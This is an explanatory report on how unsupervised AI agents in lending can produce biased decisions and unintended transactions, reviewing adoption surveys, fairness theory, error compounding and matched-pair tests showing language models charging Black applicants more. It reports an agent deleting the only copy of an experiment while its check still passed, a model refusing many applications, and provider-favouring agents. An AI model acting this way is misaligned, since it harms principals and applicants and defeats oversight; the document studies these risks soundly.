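# Algorithmic bias and financial harm from AI agents acting without supervision

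## AI agents that act with money, and what counts as bias and financial harm

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking steps in software, such as placing an order or moving money. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A small lender might put an AI agent in charge of its personal loans. Overnight, with no staff at work, the agent could answer forty applications. For each one, it reads the applicant's bank statements, buys a credit bureau report, and decides whether to lend. If it approves the loan, it sets an interest rate and emails an offer that binds the lender as soon as the applicant accepts.

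The lender in this invented case is the agent's principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's operation is unsupervised because no person reviews a decision before it takes effect. The agent may show bias by treating some applicants worse than others for no good reason. It may also commit the lender to an unintended transaction, which is a payment, trade, price or contract that the principal did not ask for and would not have approved, such as a loan at 0.9% when the listed rate is 9%. If a clerk spots the misplaced decimal point eleven days after the first wrong offer, the detection delay is eleven days.

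### What makes a system an agent

The agent in the example runs in a loop. Ordinary software gives the language model a goal (process tonight's applications within the lending policy), the text of an application, and a list of tools, such as a credit bureau lookup or the email system. The model returns text. If the text names a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until a reply marks the job as finished. The contents of the bureau report affect what happens in the next round, so nobody writes out the exact steps for a given applicant in advance.

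A credit score has no such loop. A fixed formula computes it from a fixed list of inputs, such as missed payments and outstanding debts, so the same inputs always give the same score. A person or a separate rule then decides what to do with it. Zhang and Garvey (2025), in *From automation to autonomy*, describe traditional scoring as a snapshot of risk at one moment, and expect agents to reassess borrowers continuously from live transactions and behaviour. An agent can also take in material that no scoring formula accepts, such as a covering letter or the name of an employer. Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, the same file may get a different answer on a second run.

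A chatbot may run on the same model as the lender's agent, but it only produces text. If a bank's chatbot misquotes a rate, the customer sees a wrong number, whereas the same error by the lender's agent may create a contract. Zhang and Garvey give the example of a banking assistant that goes from advising to acting. It detects that a customer has spare savings and an unpaid credit card balance, suggests a payment, and then makes the transfer itself. Whether it needs the customer's approval depends on limits the customer has set.

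Published definitions of AI agents tend to include independence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes agents in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as systems that can plan and carry out complex goals independently. *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market scan by the American research organisation FinRegLab, describes them as systems that can "make and execute decisions without ongoing human engagement". It is more useful to treat being an agent and acting independently as separate properties. The lender's agent would still be an agent if a loan officer had to sign off each offer, and the amount of human sign-off varies a great deal.

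### Grades of supervision

| Grade | What it would look like at the lender |
|---|---|
| A person approves each act | A loan officer reads every offer and presses "send" |
| A person approves only some acts | Loans under £2,000 go out at once; larger ones wait for an officer |
| A person watches and can intervene | An officer follows the offers on a screen and can halt the agent, but each offer goes out unless the officer steps in |
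| A person reviews afterwards, or never | A manager samples last month's loans, or nobody looks |

An approval point is a step at which an agent must stop until a person agrees. If a person must approve every act, every loan offer has an approval point. If a person must approve only some acts, such as offering loans of £2,000 or more, the agent offers smaller loans unsupervised, and the threshold determines how much of the business they make up. An agent also counts as unsupervised when an officer only watches it, because an offer has usually gone out by the time the officer objects. The officer can still prevent the next wrong offer.

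These grades describe the formal arrangement, but the actual review can be weaker. For example, an officer who approves forty offers in ten minutes has hardly reviewed them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the same problem in software engineering, where the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective. In the report's survey, 55% of financial firms put the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI.

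### Group bias and choice bias

Suppose the lender's agent receives two applications with the same income, debts and bank statements. Only the names differ, and they are common in different ethnic groups. If the agent approves one applicant and refuses the other, and the pattern holds over many such pairs, the agent shows group bias, meaning it makes worse decisions for members of one group than for otherwise identical members of another. A matched-pair test like this one compares the decisions on two cases that are identical except for one feature. The name is a proxy, a piece of information that indirectly reveals a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A postcode can also be a proxy, so removing the ethnicity question from the application form may not prevent the bias.

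Choice bias is an agent's systematic tendency to favour options for reasons irrelevant to its principal's interest, such as a product's place on the page, whoever the customer is. For example, the lender's agent buys credit reports each night. If it keeps buying from the bureau at the top of the list when the third one down sells the same report for less, no applicant is harmed, but the lender overpays on forty purchases.

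American discrimination law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and British law draws a broadly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that ignores the protected characteristic still burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. If an agent raises the interest rate because a name suggests a particular ethnicity, that is disparate treatment. If it refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, it may turn away far more recent immigrants than other people, even though the rule mentions no group. Whether that amounts to disparate impact depends on the justification, for instance on how well a short stay at an address predicts missed payments.

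A matched-pair test is good at finding disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact entirely. If a rule refuses applicants who have not lived at their address long enough, two matched applicants who have each lived at theirs for eighteen months are both refused, and the test finds no difference in treatment. Measuring the rule's effect requires comparing whole groups, commonly with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group.

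Choice bias can also contribute to unequal outcomes. Suppose the lender can fund only thirty loans a night, and the agent favours files near the top of its list, where the earliest applications appear. If people in one ethnic group more often work evening shifts and apply late, they will miss out on loans more often, even though ethnicity plays no part in the order of the files. Checking only how the agent handles names would not reveal the cause.

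### Who bears the harm

An agent's decision can harm a person by refusing them or by charging them more. Price differences are often small enough to be measured in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. On an £8,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, a rate 50 basis points higher (9.5% a year where an identical applicant pays 9%) costs the borrower about £67 in extra interest. Few borrowers would notice, but a lender that charges thousands of people from one group the higher rate takes a good deal of money from them in total.

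The principal bears the cost of most unintended transactions. For example, the same £8,000 loan earns the lender roughly £1,050 less interest at 0.9% than at 9%. A principal can also be a consumer, such as a shopper whose own agent buys the wrong flight. FinRegLab lists misaligned incentives, poor instructions, and a gradual drift in the system's objectives as ways consumers' agents could damage the finances they are supposed to look after.

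AI agents can also harm people who never deal with them. Shoppers pay more if rival shops' pricing agents all gradually raise prices. Anyone holding an asset loses money if many agents sell it at once and push its price down. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the second risk in November 2026 and, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The market-wide danger remains a concern about the future. FinRegLab says it depends on autonomous agents reaching sufficient scale, and very few agents trade, at least among British firms.

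A single decision can harm one party and benefit another. The borrower's £67 is income for the lender, and the loan at 0.9% harms the lender but benefits whoever received it. When the agent refuses a sound applicant, the applicant goes without the loan and the lender loses the interest, while a competitor may gain a good customer. Firms are often least likely to discover the harm that falls on people outside them. A lender's accounts will eventually show the cheap loans, but overcharging looks like profit, and an applicant who pays too much has no identical applicant to compare terms with.

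### How far firms and consumers use agents

The most detailed official figures come from the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published a joint survey in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey drew responses from 196 firms, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 80% had agents deployed and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year. The picture changes once one asks what the agents may do:

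| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Firms could fall into several rows at once. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and the invented lender would belong in that group. Unsupervised operation may extend beyond this 2%, because nearly half the firms had an agent that executes actions within predefined rules, and such an agent may act without a person checking each action first. The rules limit what can go wrong, but they don't provide that check.

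Firms are most cautious about letting agents act with money. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The largest firms appear to be cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. The article also notes that the UK sample is small and that firms reported on themselves.

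Firms' knowledge of the AI they run is weaker. Of the 105 firms, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such outside systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. These figures cover AI in general, including agents, and suggest that a fair number of firms would struggle to say whether a system treats their customers equally.

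Surveys elsewhere give higher or vaguer numbers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose respondents worldwide included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, found that 52% of firms were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. Fintechs made up more than half of the sample, so the overall figure probably overstates adoption across the industry, where older institutions still hold most of the money. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of surveyed banks used either general-purpose AI or agents in processes that involve consumers. That figure includes chatbots as well as agents, and the common uses, such as flagging suspicious activity and helping call-centre staff, are very different from granting loans without supervision. The FSB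 also describes banks as more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions than in internal operations.

Consumers have barely started using AI agents to handle their money. For the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, researchers surveyed more than 5,000 British users of financial services. According to a summary by the consultancy PwC, 67% of UK adults use AI and 16% use it for financial services, mostly to get information or suggestions. One in five would consider an AI that acts on its own within goals they had set, rising to 28% among people who already use AI. But willingness in a survey is a poor guide to how many people will hand over a bank login. These surveys also provide little information about the shops and private individuals outside regulated finance who let agents buy and sell for them.

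Adoption figures don't measure how often agents decide unfairly or lose money. Theory explains why they might. Matched-pair tests and simulated markets isolate causes, but under artificial conditions. Trials with real money are closer to ordinary use but small. Records of automated systems already in use cover actual borrowers and customers, though many of those systems are older than today's agents. Incident reports document real losses but not how many transactions went smoothly.

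## How biased and unintended decisions arise, and why missing supervision raises the cost

An agent can treat people unequally or waste its principal's money without malfunctioning. It may have learned from past data to use proxies for a protected characteristic. It may be pursuing a goal that measures the wrong thing. Small errors may accumulate over many steps, and agents built on the same model may make the same errors at the same time. Each explanation rests on assumptions, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether those assumptions hold.

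### Associations learned from past data

Suppose the small lender trains a scoring system on its old loans. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes how an algorithm uses past borrowers' characteristics and default records to search a very large set of possible rules for one that predicts default well for new borrowers. The lender then uses the prediction to set a price, and nobody has to explain why a characteristic is associated with default.

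The lender then deletes ethnicity from the data. If one ethnic group defaulted more often on the old loans because its members had less in savings, and the lender never recorded savings, ethnicity would have improved the algorithm's predictions. Anything that reveals ethnicity, most obviously postcode, would therefore improve them too. If the lender also deletes postcode, the algorithm can recover much of the same information from the branch where the applicant opened an account or the shops on a bank statement.

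Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call this outcome "virtually inevitable" when the protected characteristic helps to predict the result and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Banning the familiar proxies then only makes the system use less familiar ones. In the lender's case, recording savings would do more good than banning proxies, because ethnicity would no longer improve the prediction.

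Not every unequal burden comes from a proxy in this sense. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose system charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the genes, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans. But membership would probably predict claims just as well if the insurer took race into account, so its predictive value doesn't come from its link to race.

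Removing information can also make prices less equal. Suppose that, among applicants with less than two years of credit history, long-settled residents default 20% of the time and recent immigrants 8%, and that the groups are equal in size. A system with data on which group each applicant belongs to predicts 20% and 8%. Without that data, it predicts 14% for everybody, and the immigrants pay for a risk they don't pose. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about biased school references: an algorithm needs data on race to learn that one group's references understate its later grades. Using race that way may be unlawful. Gillis and Spiess produced wider price gaps by restricting inputs in a simulation based on Boston mortgage applications from 1990. They had to simulate the defaults, so their result shows what is possible but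 doesn't measure what happens at actual lenders.

The argument applies only partly to a language model. The model wasn't trained to predict this lender's defaults, so nothing pushes it towards the best available proxy. It learned its associations from text in which names and neighbourhoods appear alongside descriptions of wealth or debt, and those associations could sway a decision even if they don't help predict repayment. It is unclear from theory how large that effect is or which group it favours.

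### A goal that measures the wrong thing

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often treat as one. The "trainer" uses past data to build the rule that best achieves some objective, and the "screener" is the finished rule that scores each applicant. A person picks the objective, and the screener is extremely sensitive to that choice. If a lender asks for a rule that predicts which applications its loan officers used to approve, the rule will copy the officers' preferences, including any prejudice. If it asks for the most profitable customers, the rule may favor people who often pay late and owe fees. Even a rule that predicts default relies on incomplete data, because the lender knows the repayment record only of people it approved.

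Agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, which leave out most of what the principal cares about. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved because the outcome check did not cover the lost data. Similarly, an agent told to clear all unpaid invoices by Friday could pay a duplicate, and the unintended payment would count towards its target.

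In *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* (2024), Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, warns that a provider could design agents to favour itself over the customer. An agent used by both sides of a deal may also struggle to act in the best interest of either. Such conflicts of interest would bias the agent's choices. A savings agent, for example, might keep recommending the account its provider offers.

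### Why fairness measures conflict

A lender that adds fairness to the system's goal has to choose a measure of fairness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. In lending terms, about 20% of the applicants who receive a score of 20% should default, whichever group they belong to. People who would repay should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the system predicts every outcome perfectly or the two groups default at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to loan officers.

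Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that shows the conflict in numbers. The paper concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the lender's system flags likely defaulters and refuses them. In this case, p is the share of a group that would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the system fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good borrowers it flags.

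Let 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. For every 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 40 | 80 |
| All good borrowers | 900 | 800 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged (FPR) | 4.4% | 10% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of defaulters, but a good borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The lender could lower the share of good borrowers flagged in group B to 4.4% while keeping flags equally reliable, but it would then miss 73% of that group's defaulters instead of 40%. It could also reach 4.4% while still catching 60% of defaulters in both groups, but flags would then be right 77% of the time in group B and 60% in group A, so flagged applicants in the two groups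 would pose different risks. Better prediction shrinks the gap, but the lender still has to choose who bears the remaining errors. The formula also takes the default rates as given, even if past discrimination helped to produce them.

### Small errors over many steps

To process one application, an agent may open files, read statements, call a credit bureau, copy figures and calculate a rate. If it gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To get 99% of such tasks right, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

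Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that similar arithmetic explains how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a half-life of about 69 steps.

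Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake is no more likely on a difficult file or just after another mistake. Suppose instead the agent makes no errors on nine applications out of ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but now processes about 90% of applications without error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports such clustering in simulated household tasks, where simple multiplication understated how often agents finished without a mistake. The average does not show that nearly all the errors fall on people with difficult files, who may mostly be applicants with foreign bank statements or irregular pay.

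The 60% figure also assumes no self-correction, so a single mistake ruins the whole task. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds a checker to the calculation. It catches a share c of errors and repairs a share r of those it catches. It also raises false alarms on a share f of correct steps, and a share b of those alarms leads to a "correction" that breaks the step. The reliability of each step becomes:

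p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

In Dastidar's test of a commercial spreadsheet agent, run by the company that sells the agent, the checker caught about 20% of faulty tasks and repaired about 75% of those, and its false alarms caused no observed damage. If the same rates applied to single steps, they would raise the 60% success rate only to about 65%. If the checker also questioned 5% of correct steps and spoiled half of those, success would fall to 18%. Such damage is plausible, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on many earlier studies, lists self-correction among the things that can make a model's reasoning worse.

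Rahman and colleagues tested how often agents recover without such a checker. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A step that followed a wrong step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong than one that followed a correct step. Software agents recovered more often because their environment gives rich feedback, such as error messages, but a loan offer at the wrong rate produces no error message.

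Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted in February 2026 a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate fell during a task for every model. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot show that the rate falls during a task. The easy and difficult files above would produce the same pattern. The difficult files fail early and the easy ones remain, so the overall failure rate drops even though each file's own rate stays the same.

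Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in the short and long versions. A reliability of 99% measured on short tasks may therefore be too optimistic for long ones, whereas self-correction and clustering make the 60% figure too pessimistic. Still, in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the simple curve, a geometric decline, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success held steady up to a critical length, then fell sharply.

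### Many agents built on the same model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If they judge independently, one good borrower in a thousand is refused by all three. If they use the same model and it gives them all the same answer, one in ten is refused by all three. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, a refused borrower gains nothing by trying the other two.

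Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that reasoning. The calculation assumes that each lender approves everybody above a fixed threshold, so independent judgement produces more loans. If the number of openings is fixed, as with jobs, a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan expect lending to work roughly like hiring, because creditors have a certain amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The assumption of a fixed number seems to fit loans less well than jobs, since a lender with many sound applicants can often raise more money. Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without loans therefore depends on whether funds or approval thresholds limit lending, and that can differ from one market to another.

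A shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each pick one candidate from the same pool, in random order. Each can rely on its own imperfect ranking or on a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both rank for themselves, the second firm often has a different favourite, who is still available. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, this independent judgment can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off. This does not happen if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in another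 model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

The timing of financial losses also matters. If 100 firms each have an agent with a 1% chance per day of making a $10,000 mistake, their total expected loss is $10,000 a day, whether or not the agents err together. Independent mistakes spread the losses in small amounts over most days, but if all the agents fail on the same days, the firms lose $1 million at once about every 100 days. The Bank of England worries about market swings. Phillips also fears bank runs and notes that a fault at one provider could affect a large share of the population.

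*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that a common underlying model or common training data is enough to make different systems fail the same people, even when firms buy different products. Experiments, including those in simulated markets, can test how closely today's language models agree in their errors.

### What an unnoticed error costs

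The total loss from an agent's errors depends on how long they continue:

Loss = decisions per day × error rate × average loss × detection delay

The average loss is the loss per wrong decision, and the delay is in days. Compare an agent with a member of staff who does the same work more slowly and less accurately:

| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 2,000 | 40 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2% |
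| Average loss per error | $40 | $40 |
| Loss per decision | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Loss per day | $400 | $32 |
| Loss after 10 days | $4,000 | $320 |
| Loss after 60 days | $24,000 | $1,920 |

The agent is four times as accurate as one person but loses more than twelve times as much money, because it makes fifty times as many decisions. Fifty people making the same 2,000 decisions would lose $1,600 a day, so the agent is cheaper. It stays cheaper only if somebody notices its errors reasonably soon. After 60 days the agent has lost $24,000, which the fifty people would lose in 15 days.

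Supervision can reduce two of the terms. An officer who spots a wrong decision at an approval point stops it before it costs anything, which lowers the effective error rate. Later review shortens the delay. But if checking a decision took as long as making one, checking all 2,000 would take fifty people, so firms are tempted to sample instead. A manager who checks 20 random decisions a day and recognises every error among them has about a 10% chance each day of finding one of the agent's errors, so the average wait is ten days. If the manager checked the less accurate member of staff's decisions in the same way, the wait would be about three days.

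The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the principal recovers nothing, but errors can come in bursts. An agent that misreads its table of interest rates might get every decision wrong, which at $40 each adds up to $80,000 a day. Group bias tends to cause a smaller loss per decision and take a long time to detect. A manager could read sampled files for months without seeing that one group's rates were 50 basis points too high.

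### Consistency and ease of inspection

Human staff are a poor standard of fairness. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that people accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, and that many don't know their own reasons. A loan officer can't reliably say what they would have decided if the applicant had had a different name. An investigator can run matched-pair tests on an algorithm as often as needed, and can find out what data it was trained on and what objective was chosen for it. Gillis and Spiess add that a regulator can run a pricing rule on a test population before any customer sees a price, and compare lenders on the same population. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a shared algorithm has an advantage here, because investigators can trace unequal outcomes to one ranking more easily than to many.

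These are good reasons to prefer an automated rule to unrecorded human judgement, at least where somebody inspects the rule. Finding out whether automated lending has been fairer than lending by staff requires records from systems in use. The advantages are weaker for an agent than for a fixed scoring rule, because an agent's answers and the steps it takes can vary from run to run. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make their case conditional on record-keeping, and warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without it. The lender would need to store the agent's model version, its instructions and every tool result, and then run each test file many times with only the name changed.

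## Matched-application experiments on lending decisions

Since 2024, researchers have given language models pairs of loan applications that differ only in what they reveal about the applicant's race. Some models treated Black applicants much worse, and others showed no measurable difference. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave both results, depending on how the application revealed race.

### How a matched pair isolates a cause

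Lending records alone rarely show whether race caused a refusal. Applicants from different groups may also differ in savings or job security, and a statistician can adjust only for what the lender recorded. In a matched-pair test, the researcher assigns a different race to each copy of an application, so any difference in the decisions is due to either race or chance.

Matched-application experiments come from research on hiring. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under typically Black or white names. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice, so such studies have to compare averages over many similar résumés. A language model retains nothing between calls unless software feeds it the earlier text, so researchers can submit the same loan file under each name and collect both decisions.

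To limit random variation in the answers, researchers usually set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. They also check which group is refused more often when the two applicants in a pair get different decisions. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs and refuses only one of the two applicants in 20 of them. If race played no part, each group should receive about ten of those refusals. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would happen by chance about once in 400 tests.

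Matched-application experiments show that a change in the application affected the lending decision, but not always why. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that names that signal race also signal social class, so a difference in decisions between names may be a response to both.

### How large the gaps are

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) used 1,000 real American mortgage applications. Lenders report applications to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but the public records omit credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three invented scores (640, 715 and 790). They labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as white, which made 6,000 test cases. In the prompt, they gave the model the applicant's race alongside facts such as the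 loan amount, property value, income and existing debts. They asked it whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

The main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approving 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of the same applications labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also set interest rates 35 basis points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that higher rate would cost about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

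Hispanic applicants also fared worse than applicants with no stated race, though the gap was much smaller than for Black applicants. Applicants aged 70 got rates 17 basis points higher than applicants aged 30. Men and women got similar results.

The researchers converted the racial gaps into credit score points. With GPT-4 Turbo, a score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant would need about 120 extra points to make up the 8.5-point gap (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61). About 30 extra points would earn the same interest rate. The July 2024 version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, led with those two figures. The 2025 revision leads with 52 and 22, which are averages over eight models. The results for GPT-4 Turbo are unchanged, so the lower figures don't mean that the bias shrank or that the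 researchers corrected a mistake.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | none (approved everybody) | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.3 (could be chance) | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | −0.3 (could be chance) | 9 |
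| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 | 35 |

The average of 52 points combines results that range from about zero for GPT-4 to 120 for GPT-4 Turbo. Credit score points are also an unreliable unit for comparing approval gaps, and the raw gaps are easier to interpret. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost four times GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, but that converts to only about 67 points because credit scores had much more influence on its approvals.

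All eight models charged Black applicants more. GPT-4 did so even though it approved both groups equally, so a test that counted only approvals would have missed the disparity. Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for only 74% of applications labelled Black, against nearly 100% of those labelled white, even with up to ten attempts per application. It often refused on the grounds that race should play no part in lending. In an unsupervised system, such a refusal could leave the applicant without a decision.

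Bowen and colleagues tested whether real differences in risk could explain the higher rates, using 1,000 approved loans for which they knew the borrower's real race, credit score and repayment record. When GPT-4 Turbo was given the borrower's race, it set rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores and debts. Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments. However, the margin of error on that comparison is about eight percentage points either way, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in risk.

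In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) simulated 197 mortgage applicants with realistic incomes, debts and credit scores. They asked five open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to set an interest rate for each applicant, labelled first as Black and then as white. Rates averaged 5 to 32 basis points higher when applicants were labelled Black, depending on the model.

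The cost fell unevenly across applicants. Llama 3.1 70B had the widest average gap, 32 basis points, but gave both versions of the applicant the same rate in more than 80% of pairs. In the rest, the rates differed by roughly two percentage points.

### Names, universities and neighbourhoods

A lender has little reason to tell a model an applicant's race, but an agent that reads bank statements will see names and addresses. Bowen and colleagues repeated their test with names instead of stated race. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with distinctively Black names 1.3 percentage points less often and charged them 10 basis points more. They also compared applicants from the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. The model charged applicants from the cities with the highest shares 6 basis points more, with no clear difference in approvals. These proxies produced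 a much smaller gap than stated race, but did not eliminate it.

Cook and Kazinnik used universities to signal race, comparing Howard, which is historically Black, with Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. Gaps ranged from 1 to 16 basis points across the five models. This comparison isolates race less well, since nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the models may have responded to religion.

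*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, found that applicants' names made no measurable difference to mortgage approvals by a language model. The researchers built 1,500 pairs of applications with the same finances and location but different names, and gave them to Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. It approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the names equally.

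With so few disagreements, the test on Gemma would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that GPT-4 Turbo showed. Both results can be right, since the models and prompts differ. Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask Gemma for interest rates, which is where the GPT and Claude models showed their most consistent gaps. They also measured how strongly Gemma leaned towards approving or refusing each application, and found no difference in that either.

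Neighbourhoods had a much larger effect. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real applications that a lender had refused in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a copy of each, replacing the area's data with that of a mostly white area in the same city region. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race. On average, Llama 3.1 8B refused the minority-area versions 12.0 percentage points more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications in white areas.

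Two features of the test may inflate these numbers. The prompts had no credit score, so the models may have relied more on other information, including the neighbourhood. The pairs also weren't perfectly matched, because the average income of the two areas could differ slightly.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models for reasons. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it gave different explanations. For Hispanic areas in New York, it listed "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the matching applications from white areas. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for applicants from minority areas in 7 of 15 comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit history. American rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, partly so that applicants know what to fix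 or dispute, which they can't learn from "Other".

### Whether instructions remove the bias

When Bowen and colleagues added a single sentence before each question telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in making the decision, the approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

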